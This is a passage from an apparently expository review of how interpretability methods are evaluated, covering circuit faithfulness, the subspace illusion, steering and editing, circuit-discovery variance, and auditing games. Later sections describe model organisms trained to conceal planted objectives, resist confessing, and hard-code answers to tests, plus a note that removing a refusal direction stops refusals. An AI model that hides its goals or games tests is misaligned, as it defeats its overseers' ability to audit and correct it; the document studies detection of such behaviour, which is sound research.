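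They worked backwards from the answer. Three heads in the last layers, which they called name movers, had the strongest direct effect in favour of the right name. These heads draw mostly on the position of the right name and copy that name. By patching the routes into the name movers, they found four earlier heads that make the name movers draw less on the repeated name. By patching the routes into those four, they found heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads. He and colleagues counted three heads for this model, which doesn't conflict with this result because they swapped heads only at the last word and looked for the ones that carry the finished answer.

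### Faithfulness, completeness and backup heads

Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the whole model and *C* the circuit. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. They used an average because later layers may depend on a head's typical output, which setting it to zero would remove. Faithfulness requires a small gap

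|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|.

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out components that matter. In the network with two units A and B that each copy the input, A alone is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model stay similar when the experimenter removes the same heads from both. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit,

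|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. If *K* is A, the circuit has nothing left while the network still works through B, so the gap is large.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets *K*, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets and each functional group of heads, and found only small gaps. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap, and reached a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. A smaller comparison circuit had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but testing it with random sets was enough to show that it was incomplete.

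A network can compensate for damage. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes this compensation. An experimenter who only removed the name movers and checked the answer would conclude that they hardly matter. A small effect from removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. It helps to also measure the component's direct effect, or to remove it together with possible backups.

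### The subspace illusion

A head's output may contain several kinds of information, so researchers often patch a single direction instead of the whole output. If *a* is the activation on the source input, *b* the activation on the target input and *v* a direction of length one, then

patched activation = *b* + ((*a* − *b*) · *v*) *v*.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction *v* in activation space so that replacing an activation's component along *v* with the component from another input produces the answer a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that the search can succeed with a direction the model does not ordinarily use.

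Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose a layer's activation is (1, 0) on one kind of input and (−1, 0) on another, and later layers read only the second coordinate. The layer then contributes 0 in both cases. Now patch along *v* = (1, 1)/√2 from the second input into the first. The projections on *v* are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the difference is −√2, and multiplying by *v* gives (−1, −1). The patched activation is

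(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1).

The patch changes the layer's contribution from 0 to −1 through a coordinate that never varied in the data. Patching in the other direction gives (0, 1), so the sign depends on the kind of input, as it would if the layer carried the distinction.

Patching along the diagonal direction can change the output because it uses the variation in the first coordinate to move the second, which can affect the output. Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output. The first distinguishes the inputs but is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it has the same value on both inputs.

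Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. They trained one direction in an MLP layer, which processes each word position separately, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their outputs. They then removed from each direction the part that later steps do not read. For the residual stream, they approximated this by removing the part that the name movers do not read.

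| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

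A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the entire layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so its existence doesn't depend on anything the layer learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

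### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how information really spreads across a network, and argue that the test for a disconnected part can also rule out faithful directions.

Their example is the network with *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), where *h*₃ plainly carries the signal. Patching *h*₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the direction's disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8. But the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and this one is shorter. Once rescaled, it gives 5 again. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test flags neither direction in this network.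 The network is a poor stand-in for GPT-2 here because its real signal passes through the same three units, whereas in GPT-2 the real signal bypasses the MLP layer.

Wu and colleagues make a more general point that holds despite this problem. Activations ordinarily vary in some directions that have no effect on later layers, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part. The important question is how much of the effect remains without that part, since its presence alone doesn't discredit the direction.

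They also question whether there was an effect to explain. They argue that if a direction flips only 4.2% of answers, the search for one has failed, since their own work with DAS has matched the predicted answer about 85% of the time. They add that a percentage fall in logit difference can mislead, because it is about 50% when the right answer's probability drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the GPT-2 case, however, a fall of 46.7% from a typical logit difference of 3.5 reduces the odds in favor of the right answer from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together reliably flip the answer.

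Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a further experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. A direction trained that way might simply insert one memorised answer.

Makelov and colleagues concede that their claim depends on treating heads and MLP layers as meaningful units. The illusory direction in the three-unit network looks like the faithful one when the coordinates are suitably rotated. The MLP layer in GPT-2 might also contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and patching one direction would separate them. They doubt this is common, and the result with random weights supports their view. Wu and colleagues are right that patching the direction shows how GPT-2 responds to an unusual change, but it is poor evidence about how GPT-2 ordinarily does the name task.

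### Activations the network never produces

The patched activation (0, −1) is unlike either of the ordinary ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is common. Suppose a network's activations for some class fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is √2 × *r* from the centre and so outside the disc. This can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured a shift away from ordinary activations in published uses of DAS, SAEs and patching along the difference between two averages.

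Grant and colleagues call a shift in activations harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. Whether a shift does harm depends on the claim being tested, because a shift that leaves the final answer unchanged may still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell the two cases apart. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could respond when an intervention pushed activations beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

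In Liu and Chen's tests, distance from the nearest ordinary activation was a poor way to detect interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. They scored each detection method by the probability that it ranks such a success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Distance scored 0.21 to 0.46 on a pronoun task and at most 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task, successes through planted pathways were therefore usually closer to ordinary activations than genuine ones were.

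A better method holds each neuron later in the network within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that also corrects unusual combinations did better in most cases.

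DAS was especially prone to the problem. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models whose hidden pathways showed up in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. This is unsurprising because DAS searches for any direction that produces the desired answer. These figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary models, since Liu and Chen designed the pathways to have large effects once triggered. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, with a version of DAS that could not use the directions that normally carry the answer. This check could miss pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range.

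### Steering and editing

Steering means adding a direction *v* to a model's activations as it runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. Researchers often obtain *v* by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. If adding a "politeness" direction makes a model polite, this does not show that the model ordinarily uses that direction to represent politeness. In the two-dimensional example, adding (0, −1) changes the output even though the second coordinate is always 0 in ordinary use.

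A large enough change to the activations along almost any direction that affects the output can change a model's answer. Suppose the right answer's score leads by 3.56, and each unit added along a direction *v* reduces that lead by 0.1. If the effect stays proportional, adding 36 units reverses the answer. But if ordinary activations vary by only 2 units along *v*, the direction normally shifts the lead by no more than 0.2, so it can't explain the model's usual choice. Grant and colleagues cite patching experiments that multiplied features by up to 15.

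A steering result is more informative if the added vector is no larger than the ordinary variation along *v*, and if random vectors of the same length do not have the same effect. Removing *v* from the activations is a useful companion test because it tests whether the model's usual behaviour depends on *v*. In the refusal experiments by He and colleagues, removing one direction stopped refusals and adding a similar one caused them. Removal can still produce unnatural activations, and other parts of the model may compensate for it.

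Editing a fact in a model's weights amounts to a permanent intervention on its activations. One method, ROME, changes the weights of an MLP layer so that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Other researchers had noticed that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resembles an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention has almost no effect without its disconnected part, which doesn't affect the output by itself. The edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

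### Causal scrubbing and worst-case tests

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, which tests a whole explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Suppose that, according to the explanation, certain heads pass on only whether the repeated name came first or second. Their output on "Mary and John … John" should then be interchangeable with their output on "Alice and Tom … Tom". The experimenter makes many such swaps across the network, using randomly chosen sentences, and checks whether the model still does the task as well. If it does worse, the explanation has left something out.

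Wang and colleagues did a more limited experiment of this kind on the heads that detect the repetition. They compared each effect with the drop in logit difference from patching the four later heads that receive this information. Changing the position of the repeated name produced at least 88% of that drop, while changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8%. This supports the claim that the detecting heads pass on mainly position. The same claim would not hold for the four later heads, which also pass on which name was repeated.

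Causal scrubbing can still create unnatural activations. The model produces each swapped-in value on some input, but the combination of values may never occur in ordinary use. The usual score is also an average over inputs, so an explanation can score well while failing badly on some of them.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for those failures by ranking pairs of inputs by how far a published circuit's output departs from the full model's. The circuit processes one input, and the other supplies activations for the components outside the circuit. In one task, the model continues the description of a Python function by naming its next argument. In one of the worst pairs for this task, the full model correctly chose "node". The circuit ranked "file" first and "node" third, although "file" appears only in the function that supplied the replacement activations. Both inputs were ordinary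 examples of the task, not prompts crafted to break the circuit.

Such disagreements matter more in some tasks than in others. In another task, the model must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. In one of the worst pairs, the circuit and the model both ranked "95" first and disagreed only about less likely answers. Someone who needs only the top answer could tolerate that disagreement, but not the one about the function argument.

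The gap between typical and worst results for the name-task circuit depends on what the experimenter varies. Removing random sets of heads revealed little difference between the circuit and the model, but the directed search found a difference of 3.09. Reporting only the 87% faithfulness figure would hide that larger difference.

### Whether repeated searches find the same circuit

Testing every head or connection by patching is slow, so automated methods often estimate the effects from gradients. The circuits they find can depend heavily on the settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. It reports that, in a Llama model on the later-year task, changing how a method called EAP-IG averages its scores and replaces activations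 reduced the overlap with the median circuit to 0.086. With that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 16. On the name task, two variants of the method had an overlap of 0.071.

The choice of example sentences also affects which circuit is found. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 sentences from the same set of about 10,000 and used each sample to search for a circuit. EAP-IG gave noticeably different circuits across the samples, while a modified method, CEAP, gave more consistent circuits that were about as faithful. The paper also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so a circuit found using a mixture of templates may not describe well how the model processes any one of them.

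Explanations with low overlap can still agree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Pythia models in which individual components changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. High overlap is a reasonable minimum requirement for a claim about particular components, but it doesn't prove the claim correct, since a method can make the same mistake every time. Some methods meet this requirement. In image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an overlap above 0.95 between runs with different random seeds, even for the least stable classes.

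### Thresholds fixed in advance

The dispute about the MLP direction was partly over which measure to use. Makelov and colleagues found a 46.7% fall in logit difference, while Wu and colleagues found that 4.2% of answers flipped. Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by stating in advance what they will measure and what result would count as failure.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a single-author preprint, did this for a tiny transformer that checks nested brackets. An explanation had to pass four tests:

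- The average divergence between its answers and the network's had to be below 0.0001.
- After alignment, its weights had to match the network's with a squared error below 0.001.
- Its predictions of what happens when someone patches a component had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.
- Its predictions of the damage from removing a component had to meet the same standard.

The explanation failed the first test, with a divergence 1.74 times the limit. It passed the others, but McCann acknowledges that those passes were trivial. The weights had to match because the explanation was built from the network's own weights. McCann had planned to predict the effects with a quick gradient estimate, but its correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. The replacement method has to equal the measured effect apart from small numerical errors,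 so its correlation of over 0.9995 checks only the arithmetic. When McCann used one network's explanation to predict effects in separately trained networks, it failed, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69.

A fixed threshold is therefore useful only if the test could have produced the opposite result, and if researchers also fix the method of prediction or disclose any change to it, as McCann did. For patching, researchers should specify in the plan the replacement values, how far they will push any activation, and the inputs for the final test. Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening at points that all the information must pass through, especially in the residual stream, and looking for evidence beyond the final answer. Patching the whole component or running a control with random weights would have exposed their MLP direction as misleading. For a circuit, researchers can repeat the search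 on new samples and report the worst cases alongside the average.

An explanation is also more credible if it correctly predicts behaviour that wasn't used to construct it. Wang and colleagues' circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so it should work less well when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

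## Tools tested on planted and on naturally occurring behaviours

Nobody knows the correct account of how an ordinary language model works, so a tool can pass every control and still give a wrong account without anyone noticing. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a mechanism or behaviour in a network and checking whether the tool finds it. Laboratories check drug tests in a similar way, by adding a known amount of the drug to a clean sample. Success on such a test is evidence that the tool works on other networks only if what the researchers planted is about as hard to find as what ordinary training produces.

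### Networks built from a known program

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Because a person wrote the program, researchers know which components carry out each step and can check a tool's answer. If the true circuit contains 20 of a network's 200 connections, and a tool returns 25, of which 15 belong to the circuit, then the tool has found 75% of the circuit (15/20) and 60% of what it returned is correct (15/25). Researchers can't calculate either figure for GPT-2 because they don't know its true circuits.

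Researchers can also use compiled components to test whether they understand a trained network. If they think they know what a component does, they can compile a program that does the same thing and replace the component with the result. But compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones, and *Tracr* says that nobody is likely to ever compile a full language model.

*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers that learned their weights by training but have known circuits. The training method compares each network with a Tracr program and penalises the network if swapping a component's activations has a different effect from the one the program predicts, or if a component outside the circuit affects the output. An earlier method without the second penalty produced networks that did not implement the circuits correctly.

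The collection allows a direct comparison of methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, identified the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to switch off. ACDC's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). But the circuits EAP-IG found in a Llama model changed almost completely with its settings, so good results on small networks whose circuits are known do not guarantee stable results on a large one.

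*InterpBench* argues that a method which cannot find the right circuits in its test networks will not give faithful results in large language models either. That is plausible, because each test network is tiny and does only one task. For the same reason, a method that succeeds on these networks may still fail on large language models.

### Auditing games

Language models are too large to compile, so researchers take an existing model and train it further to behave in a particular way. The result is called a model organism. In an auditing game, investigators try to discover the behaviour without being told what it is. For a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They then gave the model to four teams to investigate.

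Three of the four teams in the auditing game found the planted objective. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, note that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were one of several auditing techniques in the game, and that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. The game showed that skilled people can find a planted objective, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. Researchers also cannot repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

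Later games use language models as investigators, so researchers can repeat them as often as they like. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

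- **Transcripts.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model showed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated system to provoke confessions, rewrote these to remove what they revealed, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. They trained half the models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers, and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

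The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target and tool.

| What the investigator had in addition to chat | Success rate |
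|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the target's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

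With ten guesses, an investigator could name the right behaviour without detecting it, since it might well guess "flattery" about any chatbot. Researchers could measure this by running the investigator on the original Llama model and counting how often its guesses match each behaviour. Comparisons between tools are more reliable, because the investigator had ten guesses in every configuration.

Tools that read or change activations did less well than the best prompting tools. They included SAEs, steering, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every possible next word, to the activations *h* of an earlier layer:

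scores = *U* × *h*,

where *U* is the matrix the model normally uses at the end. The highest-scoring words give a rough idea of what the earlier layer represents.

The average success rate with these tools was 46.9% on models trained with synthetic documents and SFT, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on models trained with transcripts and SFT, and they lowered the success rate on the KTO models by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any group of targets.

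Some tools helped much more on particular behaviours than on average. One target was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, it succeeded in 8, because they revealed features related to AI governance and the investigator then asked the target about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with forced openings and text completion when it also had a helper.

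An investigator can also fail to use good evidence from a tool, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. SAEs revealed features in it for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools misled the investigator. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these up. A low score may therefore reflect a weak investigator as well as a weak tool, and the tools might rank differently with a better investigator.

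How Sheshadri and colleagues trained the target models mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on synthetic documents with SFT and 22.2% for those trained on transcripts with KTO. In the second group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some successes also depended on traces of the training data. With chat alone, the investigator rarely identified the models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When it had these models write the user's next message, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one SFT target and 14 of 16 on another. A model that acquired the same favouritism as a side effect of broad training might not mention Anthropic in the user messages it writes.

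### Readable traces of narrow training

Training on a narrow topic can leave traces in a model's activations even when the input has nothing to do with that topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 random texts before and after narrow training and calculated

δ = average of (*h* after training − *h* before training)

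at each of the first five tokens. Suppose training adds the same vector *b* to every activation, as well as changes that vary from text to text. Averaging leaves *b* intact, but if the other changes are independent and centred on zero, it shrinks them by a factor of about √10,000 = 100. Even a small constant shift then stands out.

To see what δ represented, the researchers converted it into words and also added it back to the model's activations to exaggerate the change. One model had been trained only on sequences of numbers, which had given it a preference for cats. When they steered it with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

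They then gave this information to a language-model investigator, which scored at least 2 out of 5 if it identified the general subject of the training. The investigator could also ask the model five questions, and it reached that score on 91% of 33 model organisms. An investigator with 50 questions but no information about activations reached it on 39%. Precise identification, which meant a score of at least 4, was harder. The investigator with activation information managed it on 30% of the organisms, and the one without on 1%.

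Minder and colleagues suspected that the models were overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced each activation's component along δ with the original model's component. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two. In the third, replacing the component along almost any direction made predictions somewhat worse, so the test on ordinary text was inconclusive.

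The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. Tools that succeed on narrowly trained organisms may therefore work less well on ordinary models. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. At a ratio of one to one, the investigators no longer averaged above 2 in any setting, but the mixing also made one Llama model learn the planted false facts less well.

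### The same behaviour with different training

A tool may find a behaviour more often in one model organism than in another simply because the first organism shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training so that organisms with the same planted behaviour showed it at similar rates. The three behaviours, all harmless, were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. Most organisms in each group showed their behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the group's reference model's rate.

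They trained 61 organisms from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven recipes. Several used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. One recipe repeated a stage of OLMo's original training with data altered to include the behaviour. This comes closer to how a behaviour might arise unintentionally, though it covers only one stage of training.

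The training recipe strongly affected what the tools found, even when behaviour rates were similar. Models from the more realistic recipe were generally among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering, but the ranking of recipes often changed with the behaviour, tool or base model. Changing the source of the training data also altered the results, while reordering the same data mostly had little effect. However, reordering was tested only on the baking models, on which the tools generally scored poorly, so the scores had little room to fall.

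Distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of a model organism, made the behaviour much harder to detect. An investigator using activation oracles identified the right behaviour in 41.1% of cases for the original organisms and 16.3% for the distilled ones. For distilled models whose teacher was trained with DPO, the figure was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the training documents for ordinary organisms have an unnatural style that leaves a signature, and that distilled models lack this signature because they learn from their teachers' normal prose.

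Mixing in unrelated data did not have the reliable effect that Minder and colleagues reported. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing at a one-to-one ratio substantially lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The two groups used different tools and different recipes, which may explain the disagreement. But a researcher can't assume that an organism is a harder test just because its training included ordinary text.

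The tools also did better when they could compare the organism with the model it came from. An auditor of a new commercial model may have no earlier version without the behaviour. These results come from models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or to deception. They do show that the same tool can score quite differently on models that behave the same way but were trained differently, so a score from a single training recipe is weak evidence about the tool.

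### Model organisms with damaged abilities

Training can also damage a model organism, and a damaged model may be a poor stand-in for one people would actually use. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose three checks to make before using an organism to test a tool.

| Question | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Did the model learn the behaviour? | How often the behaviour occurs with its trigger, and how often without it |
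| Did it keep its abilities? | Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chat quality |
| Are its outputs and activations still natural? | Whether a judge can tell its written reasoning from the original model's, and whether δ gives away the training topic |

If the judge is right only half the time, the organism's reasoning is indistinguishable from the original model's. The researchers rescale the measures of ability and naturalness so that the original model scores 100% on both.

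Wang, Bau and Wallace applied these checks to 80 released model organisms from a collection called Pando. Each organism had learned a hidden rule for answering yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a car. On average, the organisms scored 85.7% for chat quality but only 46.7% for the naturalness of their reasoning. One organism, trained only on one-word answers, gave no reasons for its decision even when asked. Retraining the organisms on the same rules with direct preference optimization (DPO) reversed much of the loss in scores.

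They then ran nine tools on the released and retrained versions. The logit lens improved most at recovering the rule in the organisms whose general knowledge and chat quality had improved most. Changes in the health measures explained an additional 25% of the variation in the logit lens's results. The p-value was well below 0.001, so the result would remain significant after correcting for nine tests.

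The same pattern appeared across 19 of the organisms made by Szablewski and colleagues. The success of the logit lens correlated with general knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and the naturalness of the reasoning (0.58). If the 19 organisms were independent, the true value behind the 0.58 correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The organisms share three behaviours and a few recipes, so the real uncertainty is greater.

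In these collections, the logit lens worked better on healthier models. This is compatible with the finding that narrow training makes a behaviour too easy to detect, since training may leave a clear trace of its topic and also disrupt the representations that the logit lens reads. A tool can therefore look better or worse on a model organism than it would on a natural model, and we can't tell which from the behaviour rate.

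Wang, Bau and Wallace made a new set of medical model organisms by training Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. They measured how many of the words surfaced by the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers, were relevant to the planted bias. Among models with the race bias, the lens surfaced more relevant words in those with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it surfaced fewer in those with better chat quality (correlation −0.40). A model's health therefore matters, but nobody can yet predict whether it will make a given behaviour easier or harder to find.

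All these relationships are correlations, as Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge. A recipe might damage a model's knowledge and separately change how it represents the planted behaviour. Better evidence might come from the merging technique they use to make organisms more natural, which averages the weights of the original and trained models:

merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights.

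In one model with the age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, and values of 0.6 or less weakened it too much. Between 0.8 and 1, a researcher could vary a model's health with little change in its behaviour and see whether the tool's results change too. This would not completely isolate the effect of health, because merging also shrinks any trace that training left.

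They also advise against routinely mixing in chat data. In all six comparisons, adding it made the models' reasoning less natural, partly because the models picked up the style of the added conversations, including its bullet points. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in unrelated data to remove traces from the activations, but the medical models had almost no such traces.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

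Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, test explanations without planting any behaviour in the model. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model will behave when the input changes, a standard called counterfactual simulatability. They can check the prediction by changing the input and running the model again, so they don't need to know the model's inner workings.

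Their system, called CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers to real user requests. In one case, a user asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script of about 50 lines. It contained a function called randomNum with two parameters, max and min, which calculates

floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the rounded part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9.

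CHIVE investigates such an error in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers the same prompt 30 times. Gemma gave a wrong range in 26 of its 30 answers.
2. **Screen.** Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers, flags the unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it. The question stays fixed from then on, so that the later counts are comparable.
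3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and counts the behaviour again. When it renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also caused the error, while multiplier and offset did not.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, which here was that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

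The fall from 26 to 1 is a change of 83 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment is unusually clean because renaming doesn't change what the function calculates. It shows that the names affect Gemma's answer, but it doesn't show how Gemma represents the names or which of its components produce the error.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit will change the rate of this behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between these thresholds matters because the difference in rate between two sets of 30 answers has a standard error of about 13 points when a behaviour occurs half the time. The false claims were plausible, since each came from an edit the investigator had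 thought worth testing.

They removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not recur when they repeated the edit, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma. For each claim, a language model acting as predictor read the original conversation and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times: activation oracles, SAEs, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a few sentences of ordinary text.

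The score was the probability that the predictor would rank a true claim above a false one, with 0.5 as chance.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracles | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoders | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus SAEs | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

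None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no benefit on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or with the claims they had filtered out. They also varied the number of tool calls and the number of text positions the predictor could inspect. In each case, adding tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004 compared with the conversation alone. With 1,294 claims, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.012, so the experiment might have missed a very small benefit but probably not a large one.

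### Why the tools did not help

The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but rarely connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims about edits that did change the behaviour, and the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal connection for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. These clues alone scored 0.60, and adding them to the predictions made from the conversation improved those predictions' score by only 0.001, so most of the information in the clues was already in the text.

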